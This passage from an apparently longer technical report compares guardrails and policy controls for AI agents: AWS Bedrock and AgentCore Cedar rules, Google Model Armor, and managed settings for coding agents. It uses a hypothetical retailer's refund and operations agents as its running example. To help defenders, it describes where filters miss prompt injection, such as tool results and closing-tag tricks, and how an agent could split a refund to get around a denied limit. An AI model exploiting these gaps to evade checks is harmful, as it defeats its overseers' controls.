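The outcome is less obvious when a project's floor omits a filter that its folder requires. In Google's example, the folder requires a malicious-link filter and the project requires only a prompt-injection filter. Google concludes that the project's templates must include the prompt-injection filter, but doesn't say whether they still need the link filter. According to the instructions for custom floors, these override any inherited settings, so the link requirement probably disappears. The retailer could find out by trying to save a template without the link filter.

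Amazon's rule is better for a central team that wants a true minimum, because Google's floor works more like a default, which a project can replace. That flexibility would help the fraud team, whose agent has to read scam emails, because its project could set a looser floor. On Bedrock the central team would have to arrange the exception, for example by attaching different policies to different accounts. This takes longer, but the central team would know about every exception.

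The retailer could make Google's floor harder to replace by giving only the central team the Model Armor Floor Setting Admin role. That would work as long as project owners couldn't grant themselves the same permissions. Developers could still name a template in their requests.

Strict central filters also block more legitimate requests on some platforms than on others. Bedrock can mask personal information and let the rest of a message through. In Model Armor's integration with Google's Agent Platform, where developers build and run agents, a match for sensitive data in blocking mode stops the whole request. If the retailer imposed such a filter on every project, it might block customers who give the refund assistant a phone number to look up their order.

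### The same requirement for the retailer's two agents

Suppose the retailer requires every agent to have two filters, one for malicious links and one for prompt injection at the strictest of three levels. The refund assistant's team accepts both. The operations agent's team sets only a prompt-injection filter, at the weakest level, perhaps because a stricter one kept flagging supplier emails.

Bedrock's list has no filter for malicious links. The nearest substitute is probably a word filter containing the addresses of known scam sites, but it would match only those exact addresses. On Google, the example assumes that the refund assistant specifies a template with both filters in every request, and that the operations agent relies on its project's own floor, with live screening set to block.

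| Agent and platform | Malicious-link filter | Prompt-injection level |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's requirement | On | 3 |
| Operations team's own setting | Not set | 1 |
| Refund assistant on Bedrock | On | 3 |
| Operations agent on Bedrock | max(on, off) = on | max(3, 1) = 3 |
| Refund assistant on Google | On | 3 |
| Operations agent on Google | Off | 1 |

The two agents end up with the same settings on Bedrock, but on Google the operations agent has no link filter and the weakest prompt-injection filter. If a message contained a scam link and a planted instruction that Model Armor detected with medium confidence, the refund assistant's filters would block it and the operations agent's would not. If Google keeps the link requirement when a project leaves it out, only the operations agent's prompt-injection filter would be weaker.

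The retailer could miss this if it checked only the organisation's settings, which would still show both filters at full strength. It would have to check the floor in each project. AWS has a similar check, the `DescribeEffectivePolicy` command, which shows the combined policy for one account.

### Text that the filters never check

The same filter settings protect two agents equally only if the filters check the text that could harm each agent. The Converse API is one of the main ways for an application to call a Bedrock model. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail checks ordinary text in prompts, system prompts and model responses, but not tool definitions, tool-call arguments or tool results.

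This limit matters more for the operations agent. An attack on the refund assistant arrives in a customer's message, which the guardrail checks. If an attacker puts the same words in a support ticket, the operations agent receives them as a tool result, which the guardrail doesn't check. So the public-facing agent is better protected even when both agents are at level 3. AWS describes this limit for guardrails that a developer names in a request, but enforced guardrails probably share it.

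The operations team could close the gap by checking each ticket's text with Bedrock's separate `ApplyGuardrail` service before passing it to the model. But the team would have to write and maintain that code, so this part of the protection would again depend on the team.

Model Armor also has gaps. On the Agent Platform, it screens only calls made through the `generateContent` method and does not support prompts that contain documents or uploaded files. An agent that read customers' claims as PDF files would need a separate call to Model Armor for each file. Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for a company's staff, has its own connection to Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, that connection screens Google's agents and those that employees make in the app's designer, but not custom agents built by the company's developers. If the retailer's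 developers had built the operations agent with Google's development kit, staff who used it through Gemini Enterprise would not get this screening.

Bedrock also lets developers choose which text a guardrail checks. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes input tags, which mark the start and end of that text. They save money and prevent the filter from flagging the developer's own instructions. But if an application used the same tag in every request, an attacker who learned it could type the closing tag and then add a malicious instruction, which the guardrail would not check. AWS therefore recommends a new random ending for the tag in each request.

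The central team can override the tags. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, the "comprehensive" setting checks all content regardless of tags, while "selective" follows the tags. Comprehensive is the default, but the sample policy on the same page sets system prompts to selective. Bedrock then doesn't check a system prompt that has no tags. If the retailer copied the sample and the operations agent's code inserted ticket text into the system prompt, the tickets could go unchecked.

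Prompt attacks are a further exception. With the older `InvokeModel` request, the filter catches no prompt attacks unless the developer has tagged the user's input, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. It isn't clear whether the comprehensive setting changes this. The retailer should test it by sending a known attack without tags.

### Regions, models and inspect-only mode

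Bedrock policies are also specific to each region where AWS runs data centres. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* says a company needs a different guardrail for each region it wants to cover. A policy written for Virginia, where the retailer's website runs, would not cover the operations agent if the warehouse team ran it in Ireland. The retailer could add Ireland to the policy, or block its accounts from using Bedrock in regions the policy doesn't cover.

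Some models don't support guardrails, including embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. In the preview version, a request to such a model under an enforced guardrail failed with an error. The policy can exclude particular models to avoid this, and AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models. But an exclusion applies to every account under the policy, so if the central team excluded a chat model because the guardrail was causing trouble for one team, every other agent using that model would lose the filter too.

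Model Armor's floor settings apply live screening to Gemini models and, in preview, to tool servers that Google runs. Neither Amazon's nor Google's central setting covers an agent that sends its requests to a model on another company's service. Developers can still use either filter to check that agent's text, but they have to add the call to the application.

Google's command for turning on live screening for the Agent Platform starts it in inspect-only mode. Like Oathpost's observe mode, this logs violations without blocking them. Bedrock has a similar option called "Detect (no action)". The retailer might easily leave the operations agent in such a mode after a trial, since nobody would complain about unblocked messages.

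Google's templates also have an inspect-only mode, which the check against the floor may not flag. Google's list of floor violations includes missing filters and thresholds that are too weak, but not the choice between inspecting and blocking. A template could therefore meet the floor without ever blocking a message. Because a template named in a request overrides the floor, an inspect-only template might even suspend blocking in a project that had turned it on.

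Teams may also switch off a floor for practical reasons. Kong, which makes gateways, sells a plugin that sends text to Model Armor. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends disabling Google's floor when it conflicts with the plugin. According to Kong, the floor fails in some modes, such as when a response arrives in pieces. Kong benefits when customers use its plugin, but the conflict seems to be a real technical problem. A project that followed this advice would still filter traffic through Kong's gateway, but not calls that scripts make directly to Gemini.

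### When the filter is unavailable

If Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in the region, the Agent Platform skips the check and continues with the request. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. In blocking mode, the platform still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota.

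Gemini Enterprise uses the opposite default. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* says that an administrator can choose either mode, and that interactions with the assistant are blocked if nobody chooses. With these defaults, if Model Armor went down, the staff's assistant would stop working, while a refund assistant on the Agent Platform would keep answering customers without a filter, leaving the public-facing agent less guarded than the internal one.

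AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a malformed guardrail identifier in a policy causes every Bedrock call in the target organisation to fail. One typing error by the central team could stop the retailer's refund assistant and all its internal agents until somebody fixed the policy, although no unfiltered request would get through. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first. It also advises reviewing usage limits, because the extra guardrail checks count towards each account's own quota.

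Failing closed is probably right for the operations agent, since most of its backlog can wait an hour and a planted instruction could affect many customers. The case is weaker for the refund assistant if other software enforces the refund ceiling. Without the filter, the assistant might produce an offensive reply, but it still could not exceed the ceiling, and failing closed would leave customers with no answer during an outage. A company that wanted to fail closed on the Agent Platform could have its application call Model Armor directly and stop if it receives no verdict.

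### Harmful actions in harmless words

Even a filter that checked every word would miss many harmful actions. AWS advertises that its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content, so by its own figure at least 12% gets through. More fundamentally, many damaging requests contain nothing that a content filter would flag.

A content filter cannot tell whether the request "Refund 400 dollars for order 1234 to the customer's new card" is legitimate, because it does not check the order and account records. The refund is appropriate if the parcel was lost and the customer really has a new card, but fraudulent if a thief added the card to the account that morning. An attacker could also plant the request in a ticket as a polite note. A prompt-attack filter looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions, so it may miss a note that reads like an ordinary customer message.

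Content filters also miss mistakes that involve no attacker. Kiro's plan at Amazon to "delete and recreate the environment" uses words that engineers use every day. When the operations agent misreads a file and refunds 300 orders, each refund looks normal on its own. Checking those tool calls for hate, violence or prompt attacks would not stop either mistake.

The retailer could write its refund rule as a banned topic, but the filter would probably also block conversations about refunds that customers are owed. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks are more promising because they compare a model's response with a set of logical rules. However, AWS does not support them in guardrails that a company enforces across its organisation. They also check what the model says about a refund, not the tool call that pays it.

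Both companies now also let customers run these filters at a gateway. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of Model Armor on Google's Agent Gateway in June 2026. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026), from early July, described using Amazon's filters in rules that authorise tool calls. However, a gateway can enforce the 500-dollar ceiling only if it has a rule that tests the amount.

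## Rules written as code for tool calls in Amazon's AgentCore

AgentCore, AWS's set of services for running agents, includes a gateway through which agents call their tools. A feature called Policy checks each call there against rules written as code in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), which announced the feature's full release in March, security and compliance teams can write the rules without changing any agent's code.

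### Why the check is outside the agent and the tool

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* assumes that a company should treat the language model as untrusted, because it may invent facts or follow planted instructions. AgentCore therefore checks the model's requests before they reach a tool.

AWS rejects four alternatives. Scripting every step in advance would turn the agent into an ordinary program with a chat interface. Having a person approve every action would take away the agent's independence and tire the approver. Rules in prompts are unreliable because a model may not follow them, and checks in the code of agents and tools are hard to audit once they are scattered across many programs.

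Scattered code is a stronger objection to checks in agents than to checks in tools. The retailer's two agents share one refund tool, so a limit inside that tool would cover both. It would also cover a script that bypassed the gateway and called the tool directly. A separate layer is more useful when a company has dozens of tools from different teams, or when a limit depends on which agent is calling. The retailer could sensibly put a hard limit in the tool and finer rules at the gateway.

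### From a tool call to a decision

Suppose the operations agent generates a call to refund 450 dollars for a lost parcel. Based on AWS's *Policy Overview*, the call goes through four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway with an identity token, a signed digital record from the company's sign-in service.
2. The gateway combines the token and the call into an authorisation request.
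3. The policy engine, which stores the rules, compares the request with all of them and returns "allow" or "deny".
4. If the answer is "allow", the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. If it is "deny", the tool never receives the call and the agent gets an error.

The authorisation request has four parts:

| Part | Value in this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | A user whose token has the username `operations-agent` | The identity token |
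| Action (what they want to do) | `RefundTool___issue_refund` | The tool name in the model's call |
| Resource (what they want to use) | The retailer's gateway | The gateway |
| Context (the details) | Order 1234, amount 450, reason `lost_parcel` | The arguments in the model's call |

The resource is always the gateway, so the order number appears in the context.

The gateway also applies the rules when an agent requests its list of tools, leaving off any tool that the rules would deny whatever the arguments were. The refund assistant's list would include `issue_refund`, because the rules allow some refunds, but not a tool for deleting customer accounts if no rule lets the assistant use it. Hiding tools mainly reduces the number of forbidden calls that a model attempts. AWS's claim that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists is slightly too strong, since a planted instruction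 could supply the tool's name, but the gateway would still deny the call.

The policy engine can itself fail. Jinno's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine to an existing Amazon Bedrock Agent Core Gateway* describes one such failure in the preview version. When the gateway received a request for the tool list, it could not evaluate its rules and returned an error, so the system failed closed, at least in that case.

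### How to read a Cedar rule

Every Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`. The brackets that follow contain its scope, which is the principal, action and resource that it covers. A `when` clause adds conditions that must hold for the rule to match, and an `unless` clause adds exceptions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for deciding a request:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches, the decision is to deny.
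2. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, the decision is to allow.
3. If no rule matches, the decision is to deny.

The order of the rules makes no difference. An exception in a `forbid` rule only stops that rule from matching, so a separate `permit` rule must still allow the request.

Cedar denies everything by default, but AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that `forbid` rules protect against later mistakes. If somebody adds a `permit` rule that is too broad, an existing `forbid` rule still blocks whatever it covers.

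### A policy set for the retailer

The retailer could start with three rules. Rule 1 sets the ceiling for every agent. Rule 2 lets the refund assistant refund up to 200 dollars, a lower limit because anybody can talk to it. Rule 3 lets the operations agent refund lost parcels. Staff make any refund above 500 dollars themselves in the payment system. The gateway's name is shortened here.

```
// Rule 1: no agent may refund more than 500 dollars
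forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };

// Rule 2: the refund assistant may refund up to 200 dollars
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when {
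  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-assistant" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};

// Rule 3: the operations agent may refund lost parcels
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "operations-agent" &&
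  context.input.reason == "lost_parcel"
};
```

`OAuthUser` means a person or program that signed in with an identity token, and the tags are the facts in that token. The symbol `&&` means "and". Rule 1 covers everyone because its scope lists `principal` without restricting it.

The table applies the three-step procedure to four requests.

| Request | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant, 80 dollars, damaged item | Rule 2 | Allow |
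| Refund assistant, 350 dollars, damaged item | None | Deny |
| Operations agent, 450 dollars, lost parcel | Rule 3 | Allow |
| Operations agent, 900 dollars, lost parcel | Rules 1 and 3 | Deny |

The two requests are denied for different reasons. The assistant's request for 350 dollars fails because no rule permits it. Rule 3 has no limit of its own, so it permits the operations agent's request for 900 dollars, but rule 1 overrides rule 3.

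Now suppose the warehouse team wants the operations agent to refund damaged items too. In a hurry, somebody adds a fourth rule and leaves out the condition that would restrict it to their own agent:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
);
```

The gateway still denies the 900-dollar refund, because a new `permit` cannot override rule 1. But it now allows the assistant's 350-dollar refund. The public-facing assistant's 200-dollar limit was only a condition on a permission, and an internal team's new rule mistakenly gave the same permission without the condition. Anything else that can sign in to the gateway can now also issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. The retailer could have protected the assistant's limit from other teams' mistakes by writing it as a `forbid` rule.

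A `forbid` rule therefore sets a minimum level of protection, much like Amazon's organisation-wide content filter, but only against people who can add rules and not change existing ones. Cedar does not record that rule 1 belongs to the central team. If the warehouse team's AWS permissions let it edit or delete rule 1, it can change or remove the ceiling. Even permission to add rules is risky, because one `forbid` without conditions would stop both agents' refunds at once. AWS suggests using such a rule for an emergency shutdown, but somebody could also add one by accident.

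The central team can also lower the limit quickly. If it changed 500 to 300 in rule 1, the new limit would reach the gateway within a few seconds and apply to every agent behind it, old or new.

### Facts from the token and claims from the model

Rules 2 and 3 identify the agent by a username from the identity token. According to AWS, AgentCore's hosting service verifies the token's signature, so the model can't make the refund assistant pass for the operations agent by writing a different name in its tool call. But the model does supply the amount and the reason.

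The tool pays the amount in the call, so a false amount does not bypass the ceiling. If the model writes 450 when the customer should get 45, the refund is wrong but still below 500 dollars. A false reason is a bigger problem because the reason has no effect on the payment. An operations agent that follows a planted instruction can write `lost_parcel` for any order and satisfy rule 3.

The policy layer rejects values outside the permitted range, such as an amount of 900, but it lets through false values within the range. AWS's statement that the layer rejects a model's unexpected arguments is therefore only partly true. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to the wrong person. Each call would pass if checked on its own.

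The retailer can avoid some of these problems by giving the model fewer arguments to write. The refund tool could look up the parcel's status in the courier's records and reject the refund if the parcel had arrived, which would make the `reason` argument unnecessary. The retailer also shouldn't add an argument such as `approved` to let large refunds through, because the model could set it to "true" without asking anybody.

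The token reliably shows only who signed in. If a clerk starts the operations agent under their own login, as AWS's engineers did with Kiro, the token contains the clerk's username, and rule 3 doesn't match. The warehouse team might then be tempted to permit refunds for all clerks. If it did, the gateway could no longer treat a clerk's own request differently from one the agent made in the clerk's name.

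### What formal analysis catches

The four requests in the table test only cases that somebody thought of, whereas Cedar's analysis tools cover every possible request. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the tools translate rules into mathematical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For example, to check whether anyone but a photo's owner can view it, the solver searches for a request that gives a non-owner access. If no such request exists, the solver proves that. AWS has also proved that the translation into formulas is correct.

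AWS gives several examples of errors that this method finds:

- A rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". Nobody can have two tiers at once, so the rule never allows anything. The author meant "or".
- A rule permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100. This is always true, so every order qualifies.
- One rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for the same customers. The `forbid` rule cancels the `permit` rule completely.
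- A rule permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception to orders that include limited-edition products and are for more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount.

For the last example, the tool compares the old and new rules and labels the new version "more permissive". It can also show that a change removed access. In another AWS example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing app into three to make it easier to read. The new version has a separate ban on private files, which also stops people from seeing their own private photos.

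AgentCore runs some of these checks automatically. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AgentCore analyses each new rule together with all the rules already in the engine. It would probably reject the warehouse team's careless rule, which permits every refund and makes rules 2 and 3 redundant. But the team could still get the rule through, because AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes a setting that ignores all findings, although AWS recommends strict checking for live systems. One of AWS's sample commands for testing a content filter uses this setting, so a developer who copied it would skip this protection.

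A less obvious mistake might produce no findings. Suppose the warehouse team permits refunds of up to 400 dollars when the reason is `goodwill`, and again forgets to name its agent. The rule contains no contradiction, does not allow everything and does not make another rule redundant. Yet the refund assistant could now refund 350 dollars to a persistent customer by writing `goodwill` as the reason. A comparison of the old and new rules would show that refunds had become more permissive, but so would a comparison using a correct rule, because the team meant to allow more refunds. Someone who knows what the team intended has to decide whether the change is right.

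AWS's documentation contains a small example of this problem. *Understanding Cedar policies* sets a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is denied. Analysis of the rule alone would not find the mismatch, because the rule is valid Cedar and has no logical fault. Units can cause a larger mismatch. If the refund tool counted in cents, rule 1 would block every refund above five dollars.

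### Open Policy Agent

This analysis is possible because Cedar is deliberately limited. It has no loops, and its rules cannot store anything between requests. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source policy engine, gives policy writers more freedom. Its language, Rego, can search large datasets and fetch information from other services while evaluating a request. With OPA, the retailer could load its order records and check whether a parcel was really lost, instead of relying on the reason the model wrote. OPA can also return more than "allow" or "deny", such as a list of every rule a request broke.

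Rego's extra freedom makes rules harder to analyse exhaustively, so the people writing them depend more on tests. Rego also has no built-in rule that a prohibition overrides a permission, so the central team would have to write that logic and make sure every other team's rules used it. For a short list of limits on amounts and tools, Cedar seems the safer choice. OPA is more suitable if a decision depends on records the tool cannot check itself, or if the company already uses OPA elsewhere and has staff who know Rego.

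### Drafting rules from plain English

Most compliance staff don't write Cedar, so AWS lets them describe a rule in English. Amazon's example is a rule that blocks all refunds above $1,000. A language model translates the rule into Cedar, and other software checks that the tools and arguments in the draft exist. The formal analysis then checks for faults, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt.

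The sentence has to be precise. AWS recommends giving a figure instead of writing "when the amount is reasonable". It also considers "Allow processing refunds under $500" incomplete because it doesn't identify who may process them. The warehouse team made the same careless omission in its rule.

Some rules cannot be translated into code. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an imaginary bank with a rule to act in the customer's best financial interest, which does not refer to any particular tool or value. Another rule requires the agent to remove social security numbers from a note before storing it, but a policy engine can only allow or deny the call. The drafting tool sets such rules aside, and the bank has to enforce them by other means. AWS also warns that a rule can pass the checks without having the meaning its author intended,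 so the author should compare each sentence with the resulting code.

Even that comparison can miss a mistake. One of the bank's rules limits refunds to $2,500 and to business hours. AWS's tool translated it into a `permit` rule that applies to everyone, with those two conditions. This works if the bank has no other `permit` rule for refunds. But a `permit` rule can't restrict what another one allows, so if a second one allowed refunds at midnight, the bank would still pay them.

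The retailer could have the same problem. If it entered "Refunds may be issued only up to 500 dollars" and the tool again produced a `permit` rule for everyone, the refund assistant could start issuing refunds of 350 dollars. The rule's author would find that the code matched the sentence, because the problem arises only in combination with rule 2. Analysis of the whole set of rules might flag rule 2 as redundant, but the retailer could avoid the risk by writing "Block all refunds above 500 dollars".

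*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method at Google. A language model turns a safety request in English into a short Python program and a list of conditions the program must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, tests the program, and then uses a verification tool to prove that it meets the conditions. While the agent runs, the program checks each action before it takes effect.

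The team tested VeriGuard against simulated attacks in areas such as finance and commerce, with agents that used four models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time on average, depending on the model. VeriGuard stopped every attack, but so did a much simpler defence that gave a language model the same information and asked it whether the action complied with the policy.

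VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents under attack finished 67.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard and 51.5% with the simpler defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 85.1% and 68.3%. The difference was largest for the attack that most threatens the retailer's operations agent, in which the harmful instructions arrive in the result of a tool call. Under this attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 65.5% of tasks with VeriGuard and 18.0% with the simpler defence.

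These results support writing rules as code, but they are weaker evidence for the value of formal proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, the first draft of the program cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. Clarification and testing reduced it to zero before they added the proof. The proof may still matter in cases that the benchmark doesn't include. It also covers only the program, not the language model that extracts the values to be checked from the agent's text. AgentCore's gateway takes these values directly from the tool call, which removes one source of error. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person must confirm that the conditions reflect what the user wanted, a basic limit that VeriGuard shares with Cedar's analysis.

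The VeriGuard paper also compares ways of responding to a forbidden action, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. When VeriGuard blocked the tool call without explanation, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 44.6% of its tasks. When it explained the violation and let the agent replan, without blocking anything, the agent completed 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the call and also letting the agent replan with an explanation stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks. The retailer should therefore make sure that when a tool call is denied, the agent is told which rule it broke.

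### Calls outside the gateway and refunds that add up

Rule 1 would not cover refunds that the operations agent paid with a script instead of through the gateway. The retailer could prevent this by making the payment system accept refund requests only from the gateway's refund tool. Agents on staff computers have many more ways to bypass a gateway.

A gateway also needs a policy engine in the right mode. An engine with no rules denies everything, but the security company Trend Micro warns that a gateway with no engine lets agents use any tool on it. If the warehouse team set up its own gateway and forgot the engine, the operations agent would have no limits. The team might also leave an engine in log-only mode after a trial. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the gateway then blocks nothing, even if every rule in the engine is active. Developers can instead test a single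 rule in log-only mode while the others stay in force. AgentCore counts how many requests the trial rule would have decided differently, so the central team can estimate the disruption before enforcing it.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether several gateways can share an engine. *PolicyEngine* allows one gateway per engine, while *Policy Overview* describes rules that apply to every gateway associated with the engine. If the website and warehouse teams had separate gateways, the central team might have to keep two copies of rule 1, which could become inconsistent. Rule 1 names a single gateway, so it would need a change whether or not the two gateways could share an engine.

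Even with complete coverage, Cedar evaluates each call separately, so if the operations agent misread a file and made 300 mistaken refunds of 400 dollars for lost parcels, rule 3 would allow them all. An agent might also split a payment without an attacker's involvement. Explaining a denial helps an agent continue its work, but it can also help the agent get around the rule. If the gateway denied a 900-dollar refund and explained the limit, the model might try two 450-dollar refunds for the same order, and both would pass.

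AWS's newer language, Dogwood, can add up earlier refunds, but only within one session, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that Cedar's formal analysis isn't available for such rules. The retailer could instead put two further limits in the refund tool. One would cap the total refunded on each order at the price the customer paid, which would block the second 450-dollar payment if the customer had paid less than 900 dollars. The other would cap each agent's daily total. With a cap of 10,000 dollars a day, the tool would pay at most 25 refunds because of the misread file.

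## Coding agents on staff computers

Many coding agents can send requests without going through a gateway. Suppose a developer at the retailer uses one to fix a bug in the refund tool. The agent runs on the developer's laptop with the developer's permissions, much as Kiro ran with an engineer's permissions at Amazon. Its main tool is a command shell, a program that runs text commands. The operations agent has a short list of tools, and a rule can check the arguments of each, but a shell can start any program on the laptop, so this one tool covers nearly everything the computer can do.

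The agent's rules often come from a text file in the project folder, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the software adds to the model's context. *ActPlane* includes a study of these files in 64 popular public projects. Of 2,116 statements in them, 64% told the agent what to do or not to do. Software could check most of these rules in principle, but 74% of the checkable ones depended on facts that the rule left out. A typical example is "Run the full test suite before committing" (saving a set of changes to the project's history). Each project has its own command for running tests, so a central team cannot turn this instruction into one enforceable rule for every project.

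### Finding agents that nobody registered

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that Defender and Intune, its service for managing company devices, would look for agents on Windows computers so that companies could find any that staff had installed without approval. The tools started with OpenClaw, the platform behind the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and Microsoft planned to add GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Customers in its Frontier preview programme could see which devices ran OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it.

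Microsoft planned a June preview that would link each agent to its tool servers, the identities it uses and the cloud resources those identities can reach. The retailer could then judge how much harm each agent could do, which a list of devices doesn't show. For example, it could tell an agent on a designer's laptop from one whose login reaches the payment system. The preview was also meant to let Defender stop a coding agent that tried to steal data.

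This kind of search finds only the products on its list, and only on devices the company manages. The retailer would need another method to find agents on developers' Mac or Linux computers, and agents that Microsoft had not yet added to the list.

### Settings that the company controls

Once the retailer knows which products its developers use, it can try to set rules for those products centrally. For example, Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes settings for its coding agent, Claude Code, that override those of the developer and the project. They can block the agent from reading certain files, limit the network addresses it can reach, or prevent developers from turning off its permission checks. A company can deliver these settings from Anthropic's web console, through device management software, or as a file on each machine.

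These sources can interfere with each other. For example, the retailer's security team might put a file on every laptop that stops Claude Code from reading payment credentials, and an administrator might later use the web console to set only a default model. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. The console outranks the file, so the ban on reading credentials would lapse on every laptop that receives the console settings. No warning would appear, although a status command lists the skipped file. The retailer could prevent this by choosing an option that merges the sources.

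Coverage also depends on where the agent runs. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, uses Claude Code too but does not fetch the console settings.

| Where Claude Code runs | Console settings | Settings on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop, in a terminal or code editor | Yes | By default, mostly only if the console delivers none |
| Anthropic-hosted cloud session | Yes | No |
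| Cowork on the employee's computer | No | Yes, unless Cowork runs in a full virtual machine |
| Anthropic-hosted Cowork session | No | No |

Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that Claude Code fetches the console settings at startup and then every hour. If the fetch fails, it normally continues with the last saved copy. A machine with no saved copy starts without the console settings, though any device settings still apply. A company can instead block Claude Code from starting when the fetch fails, but then a network problem would stop developers from starting it. Claude Code also does not start if it cannot parse the device settings file. It replaces many unreadable restrictions with the strictest value, but ignores an invalid minimum version.

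Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the console can apply different settings to different groups. One page says Enterprise customers can do this, but another says everyone in the organisation gets the same settings. If the second page is right, the retailer would have to use device settings for any team that needed an exception.

Anthropic describes the console settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights. Device settings are harder to change because the operating system can protect them. Both apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who switches to another company's agent.

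### One policy for several coding tools

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes managing the rules for coding tools made by different companies from one place. Madatha identifies three gaps. Developers copy rule files between projects without tracking which versions were approved. Agents can work without required reviews or a limit on repeated attempts. Each tool also has its own file format, so a company that uses several tools has to write and maintain the same rules separately for each one.

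To measure the first gap, Madatha examined 10,008 public repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub and found that 10.1% of 30,581 configuration files were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. This figure doesn't show how often developers copy rules for agents, because about four-fifths of the files were GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as testing software.

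The study reports its other figures separately for agent files and workflows. Of 6,145 agent files, 58% had never changed after the first commit. Agent files were much newer than workflows, with a median age of 4 months against 17, which partly explains why people had edited them less often. The median was 0.4 commits per month of existence for agent files and 0.6 for workflows. Only 31 agent files declared what the agent was permitted to do, but the other agents may still have had limits, because a company's managed settings would not appear in a public repository.

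Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, starts with a single definition for each agent, which goes through four steps:

1. The installer computes a fingerprint of the definition and stops if it differs from the recorded one.
2. The software compares the agent's tools with its permission tier. A read-only reviewer that lists a shell among its tools fails here.
3. A compiler translates the definition into the formats of seven coding tools.
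4. For Claude Code and Cursor, the installer adds a script that compares shell commands with patterns from known attacks.

During a project, the software also requires human reviews at set points and allows three automatic attempts at a fix before referring the problem to a person. It instructs the agent to record which files and tests belong to each requirement. The agent can still edit files without doing this, but a later check flags the missing record.

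The system also measures how far a definition has drifted from its last reviewed version. If *A* and *B* are the sets of distinct words in the two versions, their similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A score of at least 0.80 counts as low risk. Adding ten new words to a definition with 100 distinct words would give a *J* of 100/110, or 0.91. Deleting the definition's only "not" would give 0.99, even though it reverses the rule's meaning. The measure can find large rewrites, but the retailer would need the fingerprint to catch small changes. Madatha acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the thresholds predict changes in an agent's behaviour.

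The evaluation tests whether the software works as designed. All 237 definitions compiled for the seven tools, and the checks caught all 45 deliberate violations. Madatha cautions that these violations were created for the checks to detect, and that the results do not show how effective the software is in real use. In one demonstration project, the system blocked a merge because one of 26 requirements had no recorded test.

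The bigger weakness is in enforcement after installation. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects tools that aren't on an agent's list. Cursor doesn't check the list, but the added script can block dangerous shell commands. As of June 2026, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce an agent's definition at run time. If the retailer gave the same read-only definition to two teams using different tools, it might be enforced for only one of them.

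### What a command's text leaves out

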